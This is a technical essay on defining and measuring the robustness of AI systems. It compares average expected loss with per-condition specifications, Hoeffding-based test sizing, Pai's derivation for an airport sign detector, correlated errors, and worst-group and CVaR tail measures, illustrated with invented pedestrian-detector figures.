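# Robustness of AI Systems: Expected Performance and Behaviour under Specified Operating Conditions

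## What it means to call an AI system robust

Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. A camera system that finds pedestrians on a clear day should also find them in rain, and a speech recogniser should cope with a cheap microphone. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists in training but, in a field study in Thailand, could not grade many images because the lighting was poor. The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be robust.

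Some engineers call an AI system robust if its errors do little harm on average over the inputs it is likely to receive. Others call it robust if it meets a stated requirement under each of a list of named conditions, including rare ones. A good system often meets both definitions, but one system can be more robust than another by the first definition and less robust by the second. The two definitions also require different evidence.

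### Loss, conditions and tolerance

A pedestrian detector in a car receives images from a camera and reports whether each one shows a pedestrian. Its *input distribution* is how often each kind of image occurs. Cars in Bergen record many more images of wet streets than cars in Seville, so the same detector has a different input distribution in each city. A *distribution shift* is a difference between a system's input distribution in training or testing and its input distribution in use.

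The *loss* is a number for the cost of a single answer. The simplest choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A developer who thinks a missed pedestrian far worse than a false alarm might charge 100 for the miss and 1 for the alarm. The *expected loss*, which statisticians also call the risk, is the average cost over the whole input distribution:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

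Here $f$ is the detector, $x$ an image, $y$ the right answer, $P$ the input distribution and $\ell$ the loss. With the 0-or-1 loss, expected loss is the error rate. Developers cannot observe it directly, because they do not have all the images the detector will receive, so they estimate it from test data kept out of training. Freiesleben and Grote consider this a good estimate if future data follow much the same distribution as the data so far.

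*Operating conditions* are the stated circumstances of use: the weather, the state of the sensor, the group of users. A *specification* is a checkable statement of what the system must do in them, and its *tolerance* is the amount of error, or of change in output, that it allows. "The detector errs on at most 5% of images in each of four kinds of weather" is a specification with a tolerance of 5%. In symbols, with $R_c(f)$ for the error rate in condition $c$, $D$ for the list of conditions and $\tau$ for the tolerance:

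$$R_c(f)\le\tau \quad\text{for every } c \in D$$

Expected loss multiplies the error rate in each condition $c$ by $p_c$, the share of use that falls in that condition, and adds up the results: $R(f)=\sum_c p_c R_c(f)$. The inequality uses the same error rates without these weights, and this difference accounts for most of the disagreement between the two meanings.

### Two detectors

The figures below are invented. Both detectors work in the same cars, on the same roads.

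| Condition | Share of use | Detector A errs in | Detector B errs in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 1% | 2% |
| Rain | 20% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Low sun | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| Fog | 1% | 40% | 5% |
| **Mean over all use** | 100% | **1.77%** | **2.22%** |
| **At most 5% in every condition?** | | **No** | **Yes** |

A's mean error rate is 0.70 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 40 = 1.77%, and the same sum for B gives 2.22%. A is therefore the better detector on average, with 17,700 errors over a million images to B's 22,200. However, only B meets the requirement. Of the million images, 10,000 show fog, and A gets 4,000 of these wrong while B gets 500 wrong. Fog appears in 1% of the images but accounts for nearly a quarter of A's errors. A still has the lower mean because B's error rate is one percentage point higher in clear weather, which makes up most of the driving.

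Both calculations are correct. A fleet operator should buy A if every error costs the same small amount in any weather. But a driver using A in fog faces its error rate in fog, whatever its average across all conditions.

Each verdict depends on choices made before testing. A's lead on the average depends on the share of use assigned to each condition. If fog rises from 1% to about 2.3% of use and the other conditions shrink in proportion, the two means are equal, and with any more fog B leads on the average too. The result that only B passes doesn't depend on the shares, but it does depend on fog being on the list of conditions. Without fog, both detectors meet the 5% limit, and A is better in clear weather and rain and level with B in low sun. The result also depends on the limit, since neither detector passes at 4% and both pass at 40%.

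Whether A passes also depends on how the list divides the weather. If the list merges rain and fog into one condition, "wet weather", A passes with an error rate of 3.8%, but that figure is an average, which hides the difference between rain and fog.

### Invalid inputs and stressful conditions

IEEE (1990), a glossary of software terms, defines robustness as the degree to which a system or component works correctly "in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". It defines reliability separately as the ability to do the required job "under stated conditions for a specified period of time". By these definitions, the table is mostly about reliability, since all four kinds of weather are stated conditions and robustness concerns how the system works outside them.

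IEEE has since replaced the glossary, but *Robustness of software* (Ladkin, 2020) traces its definition to a 2017 international standard. Because robustness is a matter of degree, Ladkin argues, the proper question is how robust a system is, not whether it is robust. Ladkin also argues that the robustness of software depends on how it handles invalid inputs, since physical conditions such as room temperature do not change a program's logic. In Ladkin's example of a hospital database of body temperatures, a program can reject an entry of −30°C as invalid by checking the range. A range check will not catch someone typing 36 instead of 38, because 36 is a valid entry. Programmers have mature methods for guaranteeing that invalid inputs cause no run-time errors.

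Those methods would not help detector A. A photograph of fog is a valid input, an array of pixel values in the right format and range, and A gets 40% of such photographs wrong. When a system perceives the world, the weather does reach its logic, through the input data. So stressful conditions, the half of the old definition that Ladkin sets aside for ordinary software, are the more important half for a detector.

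Ladkin wrote about the word "robust" because of *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a court case about Horizon, the Post Office's transaction-processing system. Prosecutors had accused sub-postmasters of fraud, and courts had convicted some of them, on the assumption that Horizon had completed the transactions in question correctly. Counsel for the Post Office called Horizon robust and explained that such a system "works well in the overwhelming majority of cases", with controls to catch the rest. Ladkin objects that the word is not used this way in computing, and that counsel's meaning is closer to reliability with a safety net. Counsel's meaning is also close to the average meaning, since Detector A also works well in the overwhelming majority of cases.

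### "Any circumstances", within a domain

The international definition for AI is much broader. The first technical report in the 24029 series on neural networks, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) jointly with the electrotechnical body IEC, defines robustness as an AI system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". The report deals mainly with changes in input data, but according to a note, the definition was kept broad so as not to exclude hardware failure and other kinds of trouble. A related ISO/IEC standard on the quality of AI systems, 25059, uses nearly the same wording, with "functional correctness" in place of "performance", according to arc42, a site that collects definitions of software quality. Engineers still use this wording, as in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways.

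No system meets the definition if it is read literally. Freiesleben and Grote cite the no-free-lunch theorems from learning theory to argue that some deployment distributions will always reduce a model's performance. For example, a detector that maintains its error rate in fog will still make more errors if mud or a lens cap blocks its lens.

ISO does not apply it literally either. Testers who follow the 2021 report begin by stating their robustness goals, including the degree of robustness the system needs, and by choosing the metrics that will settle the matter. In the second part of the series, on mathematical proof, ISO (2023) calls robustness "inseparable from the domain where a neural network is operating". A domain here is the set of inputs a network may receive, with attributes of the environment marking its edges. For a system that captures faces, those attributes might be a face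 of at least 40 by 40 pixels, more than 70% of it visible, and a camera not far above or below eye level. (Engineers of self-driving cars call the documented set of conditions an operational design domain.)

In the draft of the third part, on statistical methods, ISO (2025) puts the two ideas side by side. The draft repeats "any circumstances" as a general goal and then splits robustness in two:

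- *In-domain robustness* concerns special conditions inside the intended domain, such as outliers and rare events. For a recogniser of German as people speak it in Germany, these include distant voices in the background, a poor microphone and technical terms from English.
- *Out-of-distribution robustness* concerns inputs or conditions that typically lie outside the domain. For the same recogniser, Austrian German is an example. A developer who tests it does not thereby promise that the product works in Vienna, but users learn what to expect there.

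Out-of-distribution robustness also covers familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions. ISO's example is a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women that ends up serving a population with 80% men. Its observed error rate can change even though no individual voice is new to it. Fog was already in the domain of the two detectors, but in a valley where it makes up 10% of use and the other conditions keep their relative proportions, A's mean error rises from 1.77% to 5.2% and B's from 2.22% to 2.5%. The ISO draft doesn't separate the two cases cleanly, since it also discusses distribution shift under in-domain assessment. ISO closed the vote on the draft on 28 April 2026, and the final wording may differ.

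### Target, modifier, domain, tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote, who come to the problem from philosophy, argue that "robust" is a relation between several things and that most confusion comes from leaving some of them out. Their definition has four parts, which the detectors can fill in:

- The *target* is what should stay stable: the detector's error rate.
- The *modifier* is what changes: weather and light.
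- The *domain* is the range of changes under consideration: clear, rain, low sun, fog.
- The *tolerance* is how far the target may move: say, 3 percentage points.

A target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ if no change within the domain $D_M$ moves the target by more than the tolerance $\alpha_T$:

$$d_T\big(T,\;T\,|\,do(M)=m\big)\le\alpha_T \quad\text{for all } m\in D_M$$

The function $d_T$ measures the distance between two values of the target. The *do* comes from the study of causality and means that someone sets the modifier to the value $m$, rather than observing that it has that value. If most of the foggy test images come from one stretch of coast road, the detectors' error rate in the fog row of the table may reflect the road rather than the fog. The causal effect of fog is the change in error rate when fog is added to the same scenes.

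Compared with clear weather, A's error rate changes by 1 percentage point in rain, 2 in low sun and 39 in fog, while B's changes by 0.5, 1 and 3. At a tolerance of 3 points, B is robust and A is not. The 5% limit gives the same result, but it caps the error itself, whereas Freiesleben and Grote's tolerance caps the change from a baseline. A detector that errs in 20% of cases in all weathers is therefore perfectly robust by their definition, though it is too inaccurate to be useful. Conversely, a detector that errs in 0.5% of cases in clear weather and 4.5% in fog meets the 5% limit but exceeds the 3-point tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote account for the inaccurate detector because, in their view, analysing robustness is meaningful only if a model performs well under its training conditions. A safety requirement in their terms therefore has to set the baseline as well as the tolerance. For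 B, a baseline of 2% and a tolerance of 3 points together give the 5% limit.

The definition of robustness does not consider what share of use each scenario accounts for. Freiesleben and Grote contrast robustness with uncertainty quantification, in which analysts estimate how unsure one should be about a result and weight each scenario by its likelihood. For robustness, every scenario in the domain counts equally, so B argues against A that one unlikely outlier is enough to overturn a judgement of robustness.

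The definition still allows for averages, because the user chooses the target and the modifier. If the target is mean error and the modifier is the weather mix, with fog making up anywhere from 1% to 10% of use, A's mean error moves by about 3.5 points and B's by about a quarter of a point. Someone who cares about average error can therefore ask for robustness too, as long as they specify which mixes they mean.

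Control engineering has a stricter version of the condition-based meaning. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, start from a list of influencing factors, such as sensor noise or drift, each with a lower and an upper bound. A system has "circumstance robustness" if its statistical relation between input $X$ and output $Y$ is the same for any two circumstances $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ within those bounds:

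$$P_{\gamma_1}(Y|X)=P_{\gamma_2}(Y|X)$$

They contrast this with "strictly performance-oriented definitions" and see its advantage in the written list of factors and ranges, against which engineers can verify and monitor behaviour as well as performance. The weak point is the equals sign, which leaves no margin for change. A trained network will rarely satisfy an exact equality, so in practice a tester would have to add a tolerance.

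Ullrich and colleagues also pair robustness with its opposite, sensitivity. A driving system should ignore sensor noise but respond when a child on the pavement starts to behave differently. A detector that always answers "no pedestrian" is perfectly stable, but it misses every pedestrian. Stability is therefore desirable only when a change should not matter, and someone has to specify which changes should matter and which should not.

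### What a tester needs to know

If a supplier says only that a detector is robust, a tester doesn't know what to test. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) explains why. It starts with the common intuition that small changes in input should cause small changes in output, which leaves open which changes and which output are meant. A fuller definition requires performance under some perturbation to stay similar to performance without it, but the tester still needs to know which perturbations, which aspect of performance and how similar. Once all these details are specified, the definition fits only one system in one use.

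A robustness claim that does not specify a domain of operating conditions cannot be refuted. If a tester finds that the detector fails in heavy snow, the supplier can reply that nobody promised it would work in snow. The buyer cannot confirm the claim either, because there is always another condition to test. The claim also needs a tolerance, meaning a limit on how much performance may drop. A's error rate rises from 1% in clear weather to 2% in rain, and without a tolerance, one person can call that a failure because the rate doubled while another calls it robust because the rate rose by only one percentage point.

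The performance target also needs careful definition, because the errors that matter most depend on the use. Tamponi and colleagues give two examples. A filter that selects videos for children should keep out harmful ones even if it also rejects many harmless ones, while a shop may accept false alerts from a system that catches most shoplifters. A single error rate for the pedestrian detector would combine missed pedestrians with needless braking, so a supplier could keep the total steady in fog even as the detector missed more pedestrians.

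A tester cannot rely on the usual meaning of "robust" in the field. Tamponi and colleagues report that in computer vision alone, robustness has meant accuracy on held-out test images, generalisation across domains, resistance to natural image corruption and resistance to deliberate attack. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* describes the main usage in AI research as a property of single inputs: a model is robust at a given input if its output stays the same under a specified set of perturbations of that input. Even if a detector had this property at every clear-weather image in a test set, that would not show how it performs in fog.

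*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a review of 74 studies and a survey of 128 practitioners, says auditors should state the robustness claim before judging the evidence. The claim names the system or component, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions, and the acceptance criterion (the result that counts as good enough). Evidence about one kind of change does not carry over to every other kind, so a classifier that keeps its accuracy under random pixel noise must still be tested separately under blur or changed lighting.

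For detector B, the claim might be that this version of the detector, on images from this camera, errs in at most 5% of cases in each of clear weather, rain, low sun and fog. A tester can work with that claim, but someone still has to decide how thick a mist counts as fog. Also, B's true error rate in fog is exactly 5%, so a test on a few hundred foggy images would give a rate above the limit nearly half the time.

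## Expected loss as a measure of robustness

There are two main reasons for measuring robustness by expected loss. A general formula gives the test set size needed to measure an average, and safety engineers can connect an average error rate to the failure probabilities they already use for the rest of a machine. Test set size matters because the error rate depends partly on which images happen to be in the set. For the same reason, a few hundred foggy images cannot settle whether detector B meets its 5% limit.

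### From a test set to a bound

A tester estimates a model's expected loss $R(f)$, its average cost over the input distribution $P$, by collecting $n$ examples with known right answers and averaging the loss over those:

$$\hat R_n(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

The estimate changes from one test set to the next. Lecture slides from the Czech Technical University show a classifier with a true error rate of 17% that scores 15.6% on 1,000 test examples. Larger test sets tend to bring the two figures closer, and in 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a limit on how often they can still be far apart. The theorem, as MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it, is about a sum of independent quantities that each stay within a known range. For a loss between 0 and 1 it becomes

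$$\Pr\big(|\hat R_n(f)-R(f)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the gap between estimate and truth, and the right-hand side is a ceiling on the chance of a gap at least that large. If the tester wants that chance to be at most $\delta$, the test set needs

$$n\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

examples. With 1,000 examples and $\delta$ at 5%, the gap is about 4.3 percentage points, so a score of 15.6% is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 11.3% to 19.9%. Precision is expensive, since halving the gap takes four times as many examples. Confidence is cheap by comparison: cutting $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% only about doubles the number.

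The number of examples needed also depends on the range of the loss. If a developer assigns a loss of 100 to a missed pedestrian and 1 to a false alarm, the loss runs from 0 to 100, and the same absolute gap takes 10,000 times as many examples as it would for a loss between 0 and 1.

The bound holds for any model and any input distribution. A tester who samples at random from real use doesn't need to know how often fog occurs, because fog will appear in the sample in roughly the right proportion. Because the bound must hold even for the least favourable distribution, it often requires a larger $n$ than the case at hand needs.

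### What the bound assumes

The theorem applies if the examples are independent and come from the distribution the system will encounter in use, and if the developers finished the model before they looked at the examples.

The last condition rules out training data. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) explains that training selects a model because it fits the training examples, so a low error on them partly reflects that selection and cannot alone show how well the model generalises. Test data can lose their value in the same way. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the criticism that researchers overfit to a benchmark over time, until its scores give a skewed picture of what models can do. If a team only picks the best of 100 finished models on one test set, the correction is simple: the bound must hold for all 100 at once, which takes about 60% more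 examples at a $\delta$ of 0.1%. This correction is no longer sufficient if the team uses each score to design the next model.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether thresholds chosen under one condition still work under another. Their detectors find cars in laser scans and discard any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The loss is the share of wrong detections among those kept in a scan, and the target is a limit on the mean loss. Patel and Jung chose each threshold by a method with a Hoeffding-type guarantee, which covers only data like those used to choose the threshold. Some thresholds that met a limit for near cars failed to meet it for distant ones, and some chosen in clear weather failed in rain. Others still met the limit under the new condition, but they also discarded most of the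 correct detections. A scan with no kept detections counts as having zero loss, so a detector can score well by reporting very few cars.

Those failures appeared when Patel and Jung counted every scan as an independent example, although successive scans in a recording show mostly the same cars from nearly the same place. When they counted whole recordings instead, the failures were no longer statistically established, and neither of their two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, held enough recordings to show that any target limit was met. A conclusion can thus depend heavily on what the tester counts as one example, and the evidence about rain and distance is suggestive but not conclusive.

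Neighbouring pixels in a satellite image tend to show the same field or forest. In *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?*, Young (2026) proves that if this similarity extends over $r$ pixels, an image of $n\times n$ pixels carries about as much information as $n^2/r^2$ independent samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors. An image of a million pixels with $r = 30$ is then equivalent to roughly 1,100 independent samples. A tester who holds out random pixels and treats them as independent can report a confidence interval that is too narrow by a factor proportional to $r$. Young proposes holding out whole blocks of pixels instead, separated by gaps about $r$ pixels wide.

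In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq et al. (2026) compute their main comparisons per recording, because counting neighbouring frames separately would inflate the sample size. Their early-warning analysis uses 86 unsafe events per configuration, far fewer than the number of frames.

### From a safety target to an error rate

The strongest argument for expected loss comes from aviation. A safety assessment for a civil aircraft sets an upper limit on the probability of each kind of failure, with stricter limits for failures that have worse consequences. Engineers then divide the allowed probability among the parts of the system. They do this only for hardware, because the guidelines for airborne software omit failure probabilities by design and require a rigorous development process instead.

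A trained network fits poorly into this scheme. It runs as software, and it gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so it doesn't fail at random as a worn relay might. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, replies that the images arrive at random even though the network is deterministic. Some images get a wrong answer, always the same ones, and the probability of failure is the probability that the next image is among them. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, that probability is exactly the expected loss:

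$$R(f)=\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}[f(x)\text{ is wrong}]\;P(x)=\Pr(f(x)\text{ is wrong})$$

An expected loss can therefore go into the same calculation as the failure probability of a cable or a pump.

Pai's example is a system that looks for the No Entry signs marking restricted areas of an airport. A camera on the aircraft films the ground ahead, a neural network searches each image for a sign, and an alert warns the crew if the aircraft gets too close. The pilots are still supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with an allowed probability of 0.001 per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment allowed 0.0004 missed signs per flight. It then halved this, assuming two signs per flight and four-hour flights, to reach a target of 0.0002 missed signs per taxi operation.

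The system doesn't rely on a single image. It collects the network's answers for 12 images in a row and confirms a sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. It therefore misses a sign when the network fails on 7 or more of the 12. If each image has the same miss probability $p$, and the misses are independent, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(\text{sign missed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

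This probability equals the target of 0.0002 when $p$ is about 0.124. So the network can miss the sign in about one image in eight, and the system will still miss only one sign in 5,000. Pai sets the required rate a little lower, at 0.1, which gives a probability of about 0.00005, a quarter of the target.

Hoeffding's bound then gives the size of the test. The tester must not mistake a network with a true miss rate above 0.124 for one at 0.1, and Pai takes half the difference, 0.012, as the permitted gap. With $\delta$ at 0.001, the formula requires 26,393 independent images from a representative distribution. Pai notes that this is a pessimistic figure and that a normal approximation would need fewer. For a miss rate near 0.1, that approximation comes to about 6,800 images. (Pai suggests that the same procedure can size the training set, but there the formula fails as it stands, because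 the network is fitted to those very images.)

The derivation turns a requirement that the aircraft miss no more than 2 signs in 10,000 into a requirement that the network miss no more than 1 image in 10. A development team can check the network requirement with an ordinary collection of labelled photographs. The derivation covers only missed signs and leaves false alarms to later work, but it gives a reason for the 0.1 limit, whereas many specifications state an accuracy without explaining it.

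### When the misses come together

The binomial formula treats the 12 images as independent chances to see the sign, but Pai's figures suggest that they are taken close together. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and needs another 20 to stop. The system has to detect signs from at most 85 metres away, so it has about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to collect its images. Glare that hides the sign in the first image will therefore probably hide it in the next.

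Suppose that in 1% of approaches the sun is low behind the sign and the network misses the sign in 60% of images, while in all other approaches it misses the sign in 9.5%. The mean miss rate is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.095 ≈ 0.100, so the network meets Pai's requirement. However, the chance of 7 or more misses in a low-sun approach is about 67%, so these approaches alone cause the system to miss about 0.67% of all signs, some 33 times the target. The other approaches add less than 0.004%.

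Other patterns with the same mean give very different results:

| How the misses fall | Mean miss rate per image | Signs missed | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, same rate in every approach | 0.124 | 0.02% | 1 |
| Independent, same rate in every approach | 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.25 |
| Rate of 0.6 in 1% of approaches, 0.095 in the rest | 0.1 | 0.67% | 33 |
| All 12 answers alike in every approach | 0.1 | 10% | 500 |
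| Exactly 7 misses in 17.1% of approaches, none in the rest | 0.1 | 17.1% | 857 |

The last row is the worst possible case. A miss rate of 0.1 means an average of 1.2 missed images per approach. The system misses a sign only when the network misses at least 7 images of it, so the system can miss at most 1.2/7 of the signs. Guaranteeing the target without any assumption about how misses cluster would require the network to miss no more than about one image in 8,600.

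Clustering weakens the test as well as the derivation. If the 26,393 test images come in runs of 12, they represent only about 2,200 approaches. With approaches as the independent units, Hoeffding's bound allows a gap of 0.042 at the same confidence, which is larger than the difference of 0.024 between 0.1 and 0.124.

Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption is false, since the images are a correlated time series and a deterministic network without memory turns correlated images into correlated answers. It keeps the assumption for two reasons. First, it argues that the requirements meet the target by construction, because random misses lie between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong. On this argument, a network that does at least as well as the requirements will also meet the target. Second, it argues that independence is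 used only to write the requirements, which testers must verify on realistic, correlated data.

The first argument doesn't work for the per-image rate. The network in the low-sun example is also neither always right nor always wrong, and it meets the 0.1 limit while missing 33 times as many signs as it should. Pai adds that every image comes from the same distribution, so the miss probability is constant. That is true in the example too, where an image from a randomly chosen approach always has a miss probability of 0.1. The network still misses too many signs because one miss makes the next more likely.

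The second argument is better. Pai's requirements include the original target of 0.0002 missed signs per taxi operation, and a tester who checked that target on real image sequences would find the problem. The requirements also limit the share of misses within a single run of 12 to 0.187. That limit would flag most of the sunny approaches, but also about 11% of the runs from a network whose misses are independent and occur at a rate of 0.1.

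But if testers have to check missed signs directly, the per-image rate no longer saves them any work. They could define the loss as 1 for a missed sign and 0 for a confirmed one. Expected loss would again equal the failure probability, and the images within an approach would not need to be independent, provided that the approaches were. However, to measure this rate to within 0.0001 with the same confidence, Hoeffding's bound requires about 380 million approaches. Sharper methods for rare failures need far fewer, but still many more than the 2,200 that seemed sufficient when images within an approach were assumed to be independent.

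Dependence between errors can also make failure less likely. For example, if every approach had one or two misses and never more, the system would confirm every sign. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports that assuming independence can lead to errors in both directions. In one set of tests, a simulation that treated all uncertain facts as independent gave too low an upper bound on the probability that an agent would break a rule. In another, where the agent's input files were positively correlated, the same assumption overstated the risk and caused needless alarms. A tester therefore needs to know how the errors are related before adding a safety margin to a figure that assumes independence.

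### Is robustness only generalisation?

Low sun behind a sign is just the sort of condition people have in mind when they ask for a robust detector. For Pai, it needs no separate concept. When conventional airborne software lacks robustness, engineers treat this as a fault in the requirements, which should have covered the unusual input. Pai treats neural networks the same way: if one fails on strange or disturbed images, its developers defined the operational design domain and the input distribution inadequately. They should include abnormal and extreme inputs in both. Robustness then becomes part of generalisation, which means performance on inputs the model has not met before, and the expected loss splits into two parts:

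$$R(f)=R^{(r)}(f)+R^{(g)}(f)$$

The first part comes from failures of robustness and the second from ordinary errors on new inputs. This approach lets engineers reuse the metrics and bounds they already have, and it pushes developers to write down which abnormal inputs they expect. So far it is only a proposal. Pai's worked example assumes a calibrated, firmly mounted camera that records the scene faithfully, so it leaves out dirt on the lens and much else that a robustness test would include.

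Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness cannot be reduced to generalisation. In the standard sense, a model generalises if it has a low error on new data from the same distribution as its training data. Generalisation in this sense assumes a static environment, whereas robustness concerns what happens when the environment changes.

Pai could answer that the relevant distribution is the one the system meets in use, including all its changes. Freiesleben and Grote consider a similar reply, that "generalisation" should cover data from new distributions. They object that this doesn't specify which distributions the model must cope with or how far its performance may fall. They also point out that people ask for robustness in things other than performance, such as a model's explanations of its decisions. Pai can meet the first objection by specifying the domain and the maximum error. The second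 is fair but matters little for a sign detector, whose purpose is to identify signs correctly.

A harder problem for Pai is where the probabilities come from. An engineer can easily add a dirty lens to the list of conditions, but it is much harder to say that lenses will be dirty in 0.3% of approaches at airports where the system has never operated. Freiesleben and Grote argue that such probabilities are often unavailable or meaningless for deployment distributions. Sometimes the model itself changes them. In one of their examples, a system that estimates loan applicants' default risk starts out fair, but after a few months privileged applicants have learned to game it. No distribution recorded before launch would have included this behaviour. Pai's partial answer is to state the period over which the distribution should stay stable and to claim nothing beyond it.

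Even with perfect probabilities, the sum can hide the part of the expected loss that matters. In the low-sun example, the sunny approaches contribute 0.006 to the expected loss per image and the other approaches contribute 0.094. The sunny approaches therefore account for only 6% of the missed images but more than 99% of the missed signs. If their contribution is the robustness part, $R^{(r)}$, an engineer could set a separate limit on it so that the sum doesn't hide it. But that would treat robustness as a requirement of its own, which is close to what Freiesleben and Grote want.

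Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* that researchers mostly measure robustness by accuracy on shifted data, and that this practice has no theoretical justification. If one classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% when the data shift, and another's falls from 70% to 69%, either could be called more robust, because the first is more accurate after the shift and the second is more stable. Ranking them by accuracy on the shifted data puts the first on top and ignores the size of the drop.

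Carvalho and colleagues propose a measure called posterior agreement, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers before and after a shift. They tested it on deliberate attacks and on data from new domains, and report that it separates models more sharply than accuracy does. It doesn't require labels, which is useful where they are scarce. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a model that is consistently right from one that is consistently wrong, so in a safety argument it can supplement expected loss but not replace it.

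The two positions are closer than they sound. Freiesleben and Grote count ordinary generalisation as one kind of robustness, robustness to the choice of sample, while Pai counts robustness as one part of generalisation. Within a single condition they would measure the same thing, because the error rate in low sun, for example, is an expected loss over images with low sun. They differ in how they combine conditions. Pai weights the loss in each condition by how often that condition occurs and adds up the results, whereas Freiesleben and Grote require the loss in every condition to stay within the tolerance.

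An airline that wants to know how many signs its fleet will miss in a year should use Pai's sum, with missed signs as the loss. A crew taxiing towards a low sun instead needs the miss rate in that condition, which in the example is two signs out of three.

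## Worst-case, tail and probabilistic measures

Several measures lie between the airline's yearly total and the crew's miss rate in low sun, giving hard cases more weight than their frequency alone would. Some deal with hard conditions, such as fog, and others with changes to a single image, such as sensor noise. To use any of them, a tester must first specify, in addition to the loss, a list of conditions, a limit on how far the input distribution may move, or the changes allowed to an image.

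### The worst condition and the worst tenth of use

*Worst-group loss* is the largest expected loss in any group on a list. With weather conditions as the groups, it is

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\max_{c\in D}R_c(f)$$

For the two pedestrian detectors compared earlier, the worst-group loss is 40% for A and 5% for B, both in fog. Requiring an error rate of at most 5% in every condition is the same as requiring a worst-group loss of at most 5%. The measure depends only on the worst condition, so a detector that errs in 5% of images in all weathers scores the same as B. It still averages over the images within each condition.

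Often nobody has sorted the data into groups. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, describe the usual substitute, *distributionally robust optimisation*. Developers take the stated input distribution $P$, consider every distribution $Q$ within some distance $r$ of it, and train the model to keep the worst resulting average low:

$$R_{\text{DRO}}(f)=\sup_{Q:\,d(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

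In their definition, $Q$ can change how often an input occurs but cannot add inputs that never occur under $P$. The measure therefore covers a winter with more frequent fog, but not snow if $P$ contains no snow.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst share $\alpha$ of losses. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, gives a form that is equivalent to

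$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\inf_{\theta}\Big[\theta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,L-\theta)\big]\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ is a threshold. The best threshold is the loss at which the worst share of outcomes begins, and the second term adds the average amount by which losses in that share exceed the threshold.

To apply this to the detectors, let the loss of every image be the error rate of its weather condition. The worst 10% of use then consists of fog (1%) and low sun (9%). For A the mean over that tenth is (1 × 40 + 9 × 3) / 10 = 6.7%, and for B it is (1 × 5 + 9 × 3) / 10 = 3.2%. Other shares give other results:

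| Worst share of use | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (fog alone) | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| 55% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 100% (plain mean) | 1.77% | 2.22% |

B is better for any share below 55%, so a buyer who also cares about conditions other than fog may still prefer it. The 10% row also gives the highest mean error that distribution shift across the four conditions can produce if no condition becomes more than ten times as common as it is now. For both detectors, the mix that produces this error is 10% fog and 90% low sun. No city has such weather, but the mean error under any milder shift within the tenfold limit cannot exceed this figure.

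Tail measures are harder to estimate than means. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) warns that estimates tend to be wrong in the tail of the losses, where CVaR is most sensitive. In a random test set of 10,000 images, only about 100 show fog, so A's measured error rate in fog will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. That error shifts A's mean error rate by 0.05 points but its 10% tail measure by 0.5 points.

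### When the tail ranks systems as the mean does

B's lead in the tail depends on using a condition's error rate as the loss. If the loss is instead 1 for each image a model gets wrong and 0 for each it gets right, all of A's errors fall within the worst tenth of images, and its tail mean is 1.77% / 10%, or 17.7%. B's is 22.2%, so A is ahead, as it was on the plain mean.

Zhai and colleagues prove that this always happens when a deterministic model's answers are simply right or wrong:

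$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f)=\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{R(f)}{\alpha}\Big\}$$

When the loss has only two values, the model with the lowest average error also has the lowest tail error. Holland calls this "criterion collapse" and explains that the error rate determines the whole distribution of losses. The collapse also affects quantiles and a large family of distributionally robust measures. Developers usually train on a smooth substitute for the error count, but Holland shows that some tail-weighted criteria still lead to the model with the fewest errors.

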